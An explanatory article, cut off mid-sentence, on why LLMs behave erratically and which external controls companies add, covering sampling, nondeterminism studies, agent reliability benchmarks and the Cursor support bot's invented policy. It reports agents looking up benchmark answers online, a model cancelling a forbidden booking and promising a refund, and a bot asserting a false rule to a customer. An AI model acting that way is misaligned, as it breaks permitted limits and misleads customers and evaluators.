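# Erratic behaviour in large language models and why companies add external controls

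## How a language model is built, tuned and controlled from outside

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Companies rent these models over the internet or download them, then build them into products that answer customers, summarise contracts, write code or carry out tasks in other software. Many of these companies find that the models behave erratically. For example, a shop's support bot might tell one customer that the return window is 30 days and the next that it is 14, or cite a fee that the shop has never charged. Few of these companies can retrain the model, so they usually add external controls, which are checks, limits and procedures that work outside the model while the system runs.

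Some of the erratic behaviour follows directly from the way a model writes.

### Choosing the next token

The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary based on the text it receives. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Software then selects one token, adds it to the end of the text and feeds the longer text back into the model. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 44%, "the" 33%, "your" 15% and "that" 8%. If the software picks "all", the model computes probabilities for the token after "So long and thanks for all", and the loop continues until the software picks a special token that marks the end.

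Each token a language model chooses becomes part of the input for every later token. If a chatbot happens to open a reply with "Yes", the rest of the reply continues from that word.

The software can choose each token in several ways. Under greedy decoding, it always takes the most probable one. This is deterministic, so the same model with the same input gives the same text every time, but Jurafsky and Martin note that the text tends to be generic and repetitive. Under random sampling, the software picks each token at random according to the probabilities, so one with a probability of 33% comes up about a third of the time. With pure random sampling, the many odd, improbable tokens in the vocabulary together come up often enough to produce weird sentences.

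Temperature is a setting between the two. The software divides every score by a number τ, the temperature, before it applies the softmax, so that a token *i* with score *u*ᵢ gets the probability

p(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

Suppose the shop's bot has written "You can return this within" and the only possible next tokens are "30", "14" and "60", with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| Temperature | "30" | "14" | "60" | Chance that two runs pick the same token |
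|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 77% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 51% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% | 39% |

At a temperature of 0.1 the bot would write "30" more than 99.9% of the time, which is close to greedy decoding. At the ordinary setting of 1, two customers who ask the same question have only an even chance of reading the same number. (The example is harsher than most real text, where one token is often far ahead of the rest. But a real answer may involve hundreds of these choices, and a difference in any one of them can send the remainder somewhere else.)

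Lowering the temperature does not correct the model's errors. If the shop's true policy is 14 days but the model favours a different number, a lower temperature makes the bot give that wrong answer more consistently.

Customers can't change the temperature setting on the strongest current models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, instructs developers to remove the setting from any request that uses reasoning, and reasoning can't be switched off in GPT-6 Astra, one of the company's top models. Customers must also omit the setting for Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. For the earlier Claude Fable 5, AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page lists 1.0 as the only permitted value. Some smaller models, including GPT-6 Luna, still run without reasoning.

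### What a company inherits and what it adds

The probabilities come from the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and the developer corrects the weights after each batch of predictions. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents the making of a family of open models, this stage supplies most of a model's knowledge and general ability with language.

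A model that has only been pretrained makes a poor assistant. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, points out that such a model treats an instruction as text to complete rather than a command to carry out. If a customer asks about the returns policy, the model might well continue with a second customer's question instead of answering, because lists of questions are common on the web.

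So the developer tunes the model, a process Jurafsky and Martin describe in two stages. The model first trains on instructions paired with suitable responses. It then trains on pairs of responses to the same request, with one marked as better, usually by a person. In their example, the request asks how to embezzle money; the preferred response declines, and the rejected one starts by suggesting fake expense reports. This kind of training is called safety tuning when its purpose is acceptable behaviour. It changes the model's weights so that some responses become more probable and others less.

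Tuning can also introduce faults that need more tuning. The K2-Horizon developers found that long training on extended tasks left their small models prone to repetitive loops. They added a brief extra training stage that used examples drawn from the models' own looping outputs.

From here on, "base model" means the general-purpose model that the company buys, including the tuning its developer did before shipping it. This is the commercial sense of the term. AWS's *Key terminology*, written for customers of Amazon's cloud service, defines a base model as one that is "packaged by a provider and ready to use", and Microsoft uses the term for the model whose weights a customer adjusts.

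Researchers usually use "base model" more narrowly. In *Position* (2025), a paper on how to test such models for reasoning, "base LLMs" are models that have had only pretraining. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares models before and after tuning, and the developers' file names follow the same usage, with Qwen3-8B-Base for the pretrained network and Qwen3-8B for the tuned model that most people would use. This usage helps researchers, who often want to measure what tuning changed. A company that reads about the failings of "base models" in a research paper should check which kind the paper tested. Below, "the pretrained model" means the untuned network.

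The company may then fine-tune the base model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as past support conversations. Fine-tuning changes the weights again, unlike the company's other usual additions.

The most common external control is a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the software places in front of every conversation. Jurafsky and Martin counted about 1,700 words in the one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The model receives the system prompt and the customer's message as one continuous string of tokens, and both influence the probabilities of the tokens that come next. Nothing forces the model to follow the instructions. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) write in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* that developers can use a prompt to request a behaviour but not to guarantee it.

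The software also adds retrieved documents to the same string. It searches a collection, such as the shop's policy pages, and pastes in the relevant passages before the model answers. The model then has the real returns policy in its input and does not have to rely on what it retained from training.

Tools turn a model into an agent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as an LLM plus a "harness", the ordinary code that builds the prompts, processes the model's answers and calls outside software. If the shop gives its bot a refund tool, the model requests a refund by writing a short piece of text that names the tool, the order and the amount. The harness reads that text, runs the refund, and adds the result to the model's input so that the conversation can go on. Because the company's own code runs the refund, it can also refuse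 the request.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a "model" from a "system". GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. When a customer complains about "the AI", the fault may lie in any of these parts.

### Five kinds of error

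"Erratic" is a loose word, and it covers at least five different errors. The shop's bot can commit all of them.

A language model can give different answers to the same request, as with the 30 and the 14 days. This is called nondeterminism, and sampling is one cause of it.

A language model can hallucinate, which means it produces a fluent statement that is false or has no basis in its sources. For instance, it might state a 15% restocking fee that appears in none of a shop's policies. Pretraining adjusts a model to give high probability to the token that came next in a text, and a plausible sentence about restocking fees can be highly probable without being true of that shop.

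A language model can fail to follow an instruction in its system prompt. For example, a bot instructed to check the order date before promising a refund does so in most conversations, but in some it promises the refund without checking.

A language model with access to tools can take actions that nobody authorised, such as cancelling an order when the customer only asked where the parcel was. Without tools, it can only write text, so it may mislead a customer into cancelling but can't cancel the order itself.

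Lastly, the shop's system can behave differently because the underlying model has changed, even if the shop has altered nothing or has only moved to the vendor's newer version. In a small case documented by Anthropic, a prompt line such as "answer directly without deliberating" usually kept Claude Fable 5.1 from reasoning at length before it answered. In the company's tests, the same line did not stop Claude Fable 5.2 from doing so, except at low effort settings. If a prompt relied on that line to keep replies within a length limit, the newer model could now reach the limit before writing any of its answer.

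One bad reply may contain several of these errors, but they can also occur separately, which affects the choice of remedy. A repeatability test would miss a bot that quotes the imaginary restocking fee to every customer, because its answers are consistent. If the test were strict, it would also fail a bot for wording a correct answer five different ways, even though the variation does no harm.

### Where the controls sit

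A company or its vendor can address these errors by changing the model's weights or by adding controls around it. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) similarly divides research on safeguarding LLMs into training methods that build safe behaviour into the model and separate modules that leave it unmodified. Ramnauth and colleagues sort the methods more finely, by where each one acts: during training, in the prompt or the choice of tokens, in filters around the model, in the surrounding application, or on an agent's actions.

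A user's request goes to the model together with the system prompt and any documents. The model then produces either an answer for the user or a request to use a tool, which leads to an action. Controls can be placed before, during and after each of these steps.

| Point on the path | Control | What it does | Changes the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before use | Safety tuning | The developer trains the model further so that it tends to behave acceptably. | Yes |
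| Before use | Customer fine-tuning | The company trains the model on its own examples. | Yes |
| Before use | Version pinning | The company requests a specific dated version of the model. | No |
| User's request | Input guardrail | A filter passes, blocks or alters the request before the model receives it. | No |
| Model's input | System prompt | Standing instructions make the wanted behaviour more probable. | No |
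| Model's input | Retrieval | Software supplies documents for the answer to rest on. | No |
| Choice of tokens | Constrained decoding | Software rules out tokens that would break a required format. | No |
| Answer | Output guardrail | A filter passes, blocks or alters the answer before the user sees it. | No |
| Answer | Grounding check | A test compares the answer with the documents it should rest on. | No |
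| Action | Permission limit | Ordinary code refuses tool requests outside fixed bounds. | No |
| Action | Approval step | A person or a second model accepts or rejects a proposed action. | No |
| Afterwards | Logging and monitoring | Software records what the system did and raises alerts. | No |
| After a model change | Repeat testing | The company runs its own test cases again on the new version. | No |

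The system prompt and the retrieved documents are in the "No" rows, but they work only through the model, which may not follow them. A permission limit is a deterministic control, which means the same input always gives the same result. If the shop's code rejects every refund above €100, it rejects a €500 refund whatever the model has written and however the customer phrased the request. Many input and output guardrails fall between the two, because the filter is itself a trained model that estimates whether a text is acceptable.

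A customer can pin a model version only until the provider shuts it down. OpenAI lets customers request dated versions such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20 by name, but it also announces shutdown dates for models it is retiring, such as July 23, 2026 for gpt-5.1-codex. After a shutdown, the customer has to move to another model and test again.

The company that builds a model runs only some of these controls. Claude Fable 5.2 comes with safety classifiers that can decline a request, and Anthropic tells customers to write code that handles such refusals. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour on its own systems. Since October 30, 2026, it has also offered an automatic review for some agent projects, where a model reviews an agent's requests for tools and permissions and approves or denies them.

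Much of the work within companies concerns agents. Researchers at MIT's Center for Information Systems Research interviewed 48 leaders at 28 organisations, and MIT Sloan's *4 areas where companies need AI guardrails* summarises their advice. The researchers describe an emerging arrangement in which agents run on their own platform, separate from the data and the models. The platform logs what the agents do, controls what they can access and passes some decisions to a person.

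## Two experiments on whether a model repeats itself

On real servers, greedy decoding often gives different texts for the same request, although it should give the same text every time. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab measured how much the texts differ and explained why.

Researchers set the temperature to zero on Qwen3-235B, a large open model, and sent it the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with 1,000 tokens per reply. The model produced 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

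All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". They split at token 103, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Later splits produced the rest of the 80 versions. This first split is harmless because Queens is part of New York City, so both replies are true. But nothing in the process prevents a split at a detail that matters, such as the number of days in a returns policy.

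### How other users' traffic changes an answer

Thinking Machines multiplied the same two large matrices on a graphics processor (GPU) 1,000 times and got exactly the same result each time. Engineers often attribute a model's varying answers to the GPU, which does many calculations at once and, they argue, finishes them in an unpredictable order. Given the identical results, this can't be the full explanation. Thinking Machines' own explanation starts with rounding.

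Computers round these numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1000 + 4, it gets 1004, which it rounds to 1000. Adding the second 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then 1008, which it rounds to 1010. Real chips keep more digits but have the same problem. Thinking Machines took eight numbers whose true sum is zero, added them in 10,000 shuffled orders, and got 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

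The order of addition depends on how many requests the server is handling. A server groups incoming requests into batches because its hardware has many cores and works more efficiently on several requests together. To compute the scores for the next token, it adds up long lists of numbers for each request. In a large batch, each core can add up whole lists. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each list among several cores and then add their partial totals. This is faster, but it changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding.

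The batch size, in turn, depends on how many other people happen to be using the server at that moment.

Most of these rounding differences don't change which token is chosen, because one token scores well above the others. But when the top two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one scores higher, and the two replies can differ from that point on.

So the server is deterministic in the sense that if every user sent exactly the same requests at the same moments, everyone would get the same replies again. But a single customer can't see or repeat the other users' requests, so to that customer the replies vary for no visible reason. Thinking Machines expects the same effect on ordinary processors and Google's TPU chips, not just on GPUs.

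Models that write out their reasoning produce more tokens, which gives repeated runs more chances to diverge. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that, under greedy decoding, changing only the number and type of GPUs and the batch size moved a small reasoning model's accuracy by up to 9% and the length of its responses by up to 9,000 tokens.

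### The fix and its cost

Thinking Machines' remedy is to make the server add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property called batch invariance. This requires changing three operations inside the model: a step that rescales numbers, matrix multiplication, and attention, which relates each token to earlier ones.

For matrix multiplication, Thinking Machines used one fixed procedure for all batch sizes and lost about 20% of the speed. Attention was harder, because the software often has to divide a long list among cores to finish in a reasonable time. It normally decides how many cores to use and divides the list evenly, so 1,000 numbers might become four pieces of 250 one time and five of 200 another, which changes the order of addition. Thinking Machines fixed the size of the pieces instead, so a list of 1,000 always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however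 busy the server is.

With these changes in place, they sent the Feynman request another 1,000 times and got 1,000 identical replies.

The researchers measured how much determinism slowed a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, using one GPU to generate 1,000 replies of roughly 100 tokens each. The standard software took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a version with an improved attention step took 42, about 60% longer than the standard software. The researchers had put little effort into speed and attributed much of the slowdown to one component that nobody had yet optimised.

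The researchers who tested the small reasoning model propose a different remedy, called LayerCast. It stores the weights in a compact 16-bit format but does the calculations with 32 bits, which makes the rounding errors much smaller.

Both remedies are changes to the software that runs the model. A company that downloads an open model can make them itself, and Thinking Machines published code for doing so. A company that rents a model over the internet depends on its provider to make them.

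### Sixteen runs of a financial task

Banks especially want identical text because an examiner may ask them to reproduce a decision months or years later. In *LLM Output Drift* (2025), Khatchadourian and Franco of IBM tested five models on three kinds of financial work. The models answered questions about three banks' annual reports using retrieved passages, wrote short client summaries in a fixed format, and turned plain-English questions into SQL, the language for querying databases. The researchers ran each combination of model, task and temperature 16 times, for a total of 480 runs.

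The table gives the share of runs with identical text. The number at the end of most model names is the size in billions of weights.

| Model | Report questions, temperature 0 | Report questions, temperature 0.2 | SQL, temperature 0 | Summaries, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite-3-8B | 100% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 56% | 100% | 100% |
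| Mistral-Medium-2505 | 56% | 25% | 100% | 88% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Consistency depended on the kind of task. Four of the five models wrote the same SQL every time, even at a temperature of 0.2. An answer about an annual report can be worded in many more ways than a database query.

With only 16 runs per cell, the individual percentages are rough. The 12.5% for GPT-OSS-120B is 2 runs in 16, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.5% to 36%. Even 16 out of 16 is compatible with a true rate as low as about 81%. Khatchadourian and Franco also varied the number of simultaneous requests. At a temperature of 0.2, Qwen2.5-7B gave identical answers to the report questions in 56% of runs with one request at a time, 94% with four and 56% with sixteen, and there is no obvious reason why four should be so much better.

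The gap between GPT-OSS-120B and the two smallest models is too wide to be chance. Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that large models are inherently less repeatable, and they recommend models of 7 to 8 billion weights for regulated work. This goes further than their evidence, because they tested only one model above 100 billion weights, and Thinking Machines got 1,000 identical replies from a model almost twice as large by changing the software that served it. The result for GPT-OSS-120B may therefore be due more to how its server was set up that day than to the model's size.

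The percentages also count any difference between runs, even a single character, so the 12.5% in the table doesn't mean that GPT-OSS-120B contradicted itself in the other 14 runs. Khatchadourian and Franco define a separate measure, factual drift, which a bank might care much more about. It covers runs that cite different documents or give figures more than 5% apart.

Some of their recommended controls work from outside the model. A bank can sort the retrieved passages in a fixed order, so that the same question always produces the same input. It can log every request and answer along with the settings. For important decisions, it can run the model several times and send the case to a person if the answers differ. They note that these controls limit randomness but don't make an answer correct.

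### Five attempts at the same task

Two customers with the same problem rarely type the same words, so a support bot that only gave identical text for identical input would be of limited use to a shop. The shop needs the bot to reach the same result for both customers. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of repeatability in agents, which take many steps and can change records along the way.

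The researchers, at Princeton University, started from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long treated reliability as more than a good average. They took four dimensions from these fields:

- Consistency: whether the agent gets the same result when it attempts the same task again.
- Robustness: whether it still succeeds when someone rephrases the request, a tool fails or the data arrive in another format.
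- Predictability: whether its stated confidence is a good guide to its success.
- Safety: how often it breaks its rules, and how much harm that could do.

They then tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two existing benchmarks. From GAIA, they used 165 questions that require web browsing, working with files and several steps of reasoning, each with one exact answer. The other benchmark, τ-bench, simulates an airline's support desk. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up bookings and changes them, and passes only if the database ends up in the correct state. Earlier work had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton group used the other 26.

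Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it, which removes random sampling as a cause of variation. They note that this may make the agents look more consistent than they would be in ordinary use.

### Scoring consistency

For each task, the researchers take the share of the five attempts that succeeded, p, and compute (2p − 1)². An agent's outcome consistency is the average of this number over all tasks:

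C = (1/T) Σₜ (2pₜ − 1)²

Here T is the number of tasks and pₜ is the success rate on task t.

| Successes in five attempts | p | (2p − 1)² |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 0.0 | 1 |

The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)².

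Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline bot that receives the same refund request five times, approving it three times and denying it twice, even though the airline's policy and the customer's situation haven't changed. This bot would score 0.04 for that request, near the bottom of the scale. A bot that wrongly denied the refund all five times would score 1. The score reflects only consistency, so it should be read alongside accuracy.

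With only five attempts, even an agent that decided every task by coin toss would score about 0.2 on average, because the coin would sometimes land the same way four or five times. A score of 0.6 is therefore a little less impressive than it looks.

Anyone comparing figures should check which version of the paper they come from. The formula in the first version scored every task zero if the five attempts disagreed, so four successes out of five counted the same as three. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public dashboard, four readers independently pointed out the mistake. The researchers also found that some agents had looked up GAIA answers on websites that host copies of the benchmark, and blocked those sites for the final version.

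Two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in consistency. For example, two agents might each succeed on 90% of attempts at a set of 100 tasks. The first always completes the same 90 tasks and always fails the other 10. The second has a 90% chance of completing any task on each attempt. If both attempt every task five times, the first succeeds all five times on 90 tasks, and the second on only about 59, because 0.9⁵ is about 0.59.

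A company can work with the first agent by finding the 10 bad tasks in testing and sending those to a person. The second agent has no bad tasks to find. It will also look excellent in a demonstration that allows several tries, because it has a 99.999% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. Researchers report pass@k (at least one success in k attempts) separately from pass^k (success in all k). Rabanser and colleagues found a substantial gap between the two for every model they tested.

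### What improved over two years

Accuracy rose a great deal over the period the study covers. The table compares an early model, Claude 3 Haiku, with two recent OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The figures come from the dashboard's pages for these models and for the GAIA benchmark. All scores except accuracy run from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. Calibration is how closely the agent's stated confidence matches its actual success rate, and compliance is the share of attempts in which it broke no rules.

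| Model and release | Benchmark | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | τ-bench | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | GAIA | 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GAIA | 33.2% | 0.58 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
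| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | GAIA | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.99 |

Calibration improved most clearly. After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Older models tended to give high ratings to work they had got wrong, while newer models' ratings are, on average, much closer to their actual success rates.

Rule-breaking on τ-bench also fell sharply. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one of the airline's rules in nearly two thirds of its attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in about 6%. The most common violation across all the models was a wrong amount of money, in a charge or a refund. The remaining violations aren't trivial, either. On the study's scale, where a medium violation counts 0.5 and a high one 1, GPT-5.5's averaged 0.6. (Another language model, GPT-4o, judged these violations, so the figures carry its own errors too.)

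Outcome consistency barely improved from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5. On GAIA, it went from 0.58 to 0.60 while accuracy almost doubled. On τ-bench, it rose by 0.03, but τ-bench has only 26 tasks, so an agent could gain that much by going from three successes to five on a single task. Claude 3 Haiku, by far the weakest of the three models, has the highest consistency on GAIA because it fails most questions every time.

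The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each attempt but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. The amount of text they generated and the number of calls they made also varied, especially on GAIA. This variation affects a company's budget because providers usually charge by the token.

The gains in calibration have limited practical use. A company might plan to let an agent handle the cases it is confident about and send the rest to a person. This requires the agent to be more confident when it succeeds than when it fails, an ability the researchers call discrimination. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them has perfect calibration but no discrimination. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scored slightly lower on discrimination than GPT-5.2, at 0.76 against 0.80, where 0.5 is chance. On τ-bench, setting aside the attempts with the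 lowest confidence helped most models no more than setting aside attempts at random.

### When customers use different words

To test robustness, the researchers made one in five of the agents' tool calls fail, for example with a timeout or a server error, and changed the format of dates and the names of data fields. Most models coped well with both the failures and the changes.

Rephrased requests caused more trouble. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each task in five ways that imitate real typing, with abbreviations, missing words and occasional typos. One GAIA-style example asks for the population, according to the latest census, of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewritten version, which a person would treat as the same question, reads "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)".

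The score is the accuracy on the rewritten tasks divided by the accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. On GAIA, the 15 models ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. GPT-5.2 scored 0.73, so its accuracy fell by about a quarter when the wording changed, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.91. Most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench. The researchers suggest this is because an airline desk offers only a few valid actions, so an agent that slightly misreads a request will probably still choose the right one. On the open web, the same misreading can lead it to run an entirely different search.

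If that explanation is right, a company can make an agent more repeatable by giving it fewer choices. A bot with five narrow tools has fewer ways to go wrong than one with a web browser and a general instruction to help. The company can also measure its system's sensitivity to wording by rewriting its test questions in its customers' style and running both sets. Batch invariance doesn't reduce this sensitivity, because it guarantees the same output only for identical input.

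### Whether a more capable model solves the problem

One could object that measuring consistency is a distraction. A model that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, so companies could wait for better models.

Rabanser and colleagues accept the point for a perfect model, but say that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep designing harder tests as models improve. Two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can still differ in the way that matters to a company, like the two that each succeed 90% of the time.

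The consistency formula implies that an agent with average accuracy a has an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)². At 80% accuracy that guarantees a score of only 0.36, and at 90% it guarantees 0.64. Accuracy has to reach 99% to guarantee 0.96.

The same arithmetic also gives the objection some support. An agent can be most inconsistent when its accuracy is middling, and has less room to vary as accuracy nears 0% or 100%. The dashboard's combined scores for both benchmarks roughly follow this pattern. The agent with the lowest outcome consistency, 0.55, has 50% accuracy, while the four agents above 74% accuracy score between 0.81 and 0.87. So the flat scores on GAIA may partly reflect models' accuracy rising through the middle of the range, and consistency on any given task could rise quickly once models have nearly mastered it. Overall reliability, which averages consistency, predictability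 and robustness, also tends to be higher for the more accurate agents.

That is still a poor reason to wait. Companies tend to give better models harder work, which puts the models back in the middle of the range. Rabanser and colleagues also found that smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency. They suggest that a larger model has more ways to approach a task and so varies more between attempts.

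Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) take the same position from an industrial engineering perspective in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. They argue that an average score measures capability, while a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and evidence gathered under those conditions. That evidence may no longer be valid after the company changes the prompt, the tools or the model. They would also count it as a success when a system detects that it lacks support for a conclusion and hands the case to a person.

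The newest models in the Princeton study date from spring 2026, so it doesn't show how consistent later ones such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are. Some more recent evidence comes from OpenRouter, a company that passes customers' requests on to many different models and continuously runs a newer version of the airline test. In its *τ²-Bench* results of November 20, 2026, GPT-5.1 ranked first with 80.0%, so even the top model failed one task in five.

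Some of those failures come from the test itself. The scoring software checks for exact strings, so in OpenRouter's example an agent would fail for writing "$23,552.50" when the answer key has 23553. Scores can also be too high, because an agent that changes nothing passes the tasks where the right response is to refuse. OpenRouter measures how much each model's average score changes between runs, usually by one to four percentage points, but this doesn't show whether the model passes the same tasks each time. An agent could score 78% in every run and still fail a different set of customers each time.

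### Different words and different decisions

OpenRouter also describes a model changing its decision between runs of the same task. A simulated customer asked to cancel a basic economy booking made more than 24 hours earlier and without insurance, which the airline's policy forbids. In one run, GPT-4o mini looked up the booking, cancelled it anyway and promised a refund of $208. In another, it cited the 24-hour rule and refused.

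Thinking Machines' 992 replies with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City" also show nondeterminism, but no customer would have reason to complain about them. A test for identical text would flag harmless differences like these, and they could make the cancelled booking hard to notice. In some products the variation is welcome. Rabanser and colleagues mention brainstorming tools, where an agent that offered the same ideas every time would score high on consistency but be of little use.

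A better test compares only the parts of an answer that matter. A shop could run each of its test cases five times in several phrasings and record whether the bot granted the refund, for how much and under which policy, ignoring differences in tone or sentence order. The pass mark depends on whether someone checks the bot's work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be a good assistant to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable where nobody does.

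Some decisions don't have to be left to the model. The airline's cancellation rule depends on the fare, the time of booking and the insurance, which are all in the database, so a permission limit in ordinary code can enforce it. The model may still wrongly promise the $208, but it can't cancel the booking.

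## A support chatbot that invented a company policy (Cursor, 2025)

A support bot that can't change bookings or refunds can still do damage by stating a false rule. This happened in April 2025 to Anysphere, the startup that makes the AI coding assistant Cursor.

Cursor had started logging customers out when they switched between devices, a nuisance for programmers who work on several machines. A customer with the username BrokenToasterOven wrote to support and got a reply from "Sam", according to CX Network's *Chatbot hallucination at Anysphere sparks customer backlash and subscription cancellations*. The email said that Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature", according to the news site eWeek. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reports that the email also called the logouts "expected behavior" under a new login policy.

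There was no such policy, and Sam was a language model. The customer had reported a fault, which the bot wrongly explained as company policy.

The customer posted about the email on Reddit and Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Users soon said they were cancelling their subscriptions, though Goldman gives no number. Some also complained that Anysphere had not been open about using a bot.

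Michael Truell, a co-founder of Anysphere, apologised on Reddit for an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot" and confirmed that customers could use Cursor on several machines. The company was then still investigating whether a recent security update had caused the logouts. In a later comment on Hacker News, Truell traced them to a timing bug that created extra login sessions on very slow internet connections, and these displaced the real one. He added that the company had refunded the customer and now labelled AI-written support emails.

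The label addresses a criticism from Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, who wrote that users hate it when a machine poses as a human. But a labelled email can contain the same false rule, and the company may still be legally liable for it.

### Why models invent facts

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces invented facts to both stages of training. The researchers, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

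A model can learn spelling because the same rules recur in millions of sentences, but birthdays follow no pattern, so reading thousands of other people's birthdays doesn't help it work out Kalai's. Models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong, because so many texts mention it, but an obscure person's might appear in a single obituary or nowhere.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how often a pretrained model will be wrong about facts of this kind. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect the model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. The estimate builds on Alan Turing's method for judging how much a sample has missed. If many species in a fishing net turn up only once, there are probably many more that the net hasn't caught.

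The general argument compares writing true statements with the easier task of judging whether a statement is true. Any model can serve as a judge by accepting statements to which it assigns a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible false statements. Half of the statements in the judge's test are true, drawn in proportion to how often they occur in the training text. The other half are false, and each false statement is equally likely to be drawn. Suppose the judge gets 10% of each half wrong.

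- It accepts 10% of the false statements. The model gives each of these a probability above 1/E, so it writes one of them more than 10% of the time.
- It rejects true statements that make up 10% of the training text. If the model's probabilities match the training text overall, it also writes statements from the rejected group about 10% of the time. Few of these can be true, because false statements far outnumber true ones and every statement in the group has a tiny probability.

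The model therefore writes falsehoods about 20% of the time, twice the judge's error rate. In full, the result is

error rate ≥ 2 × (judge's error rate) − V/E − δ

where V is the number of true statements and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the training text. Both corrections are usually small. Each person has 364 wrong birthdays and one right one, and pretraining pushes δ towards zero, since a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities.

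The result holds even if every sentence in the training text is true. Real training text contains errors, which a model can also repeat. Some mistakes have other causes. For example, DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while a related reasoning model spelled the word out letter by letter and counted them correctly.

The invented one-device rule fits this account, although the public reports don't identify the model behind Sam or the documents it had. Many software licences limit the number of devices, so such a limit is a plausible explanation for logouts, but whether Cursor has one is an arbitrary fact, like a person's birthday.

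### Why tuning leaves the guesses in

The argument about pretraining doesn't imply that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only from a database and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know". Developers could tune their models to say "I don't know" more often, but the models would then score worse on most tests.

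The researchers examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but its scoring guide may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. If a right answer scores one point and a wrong answer or a blank scores zero, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, so a model always gets a better expected score by guessing than by leaving a blank.

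The proposed remedy is to take off t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold stated in the test's instructions. "I don't know" still scores zero. A model with a probability p of being right can expect

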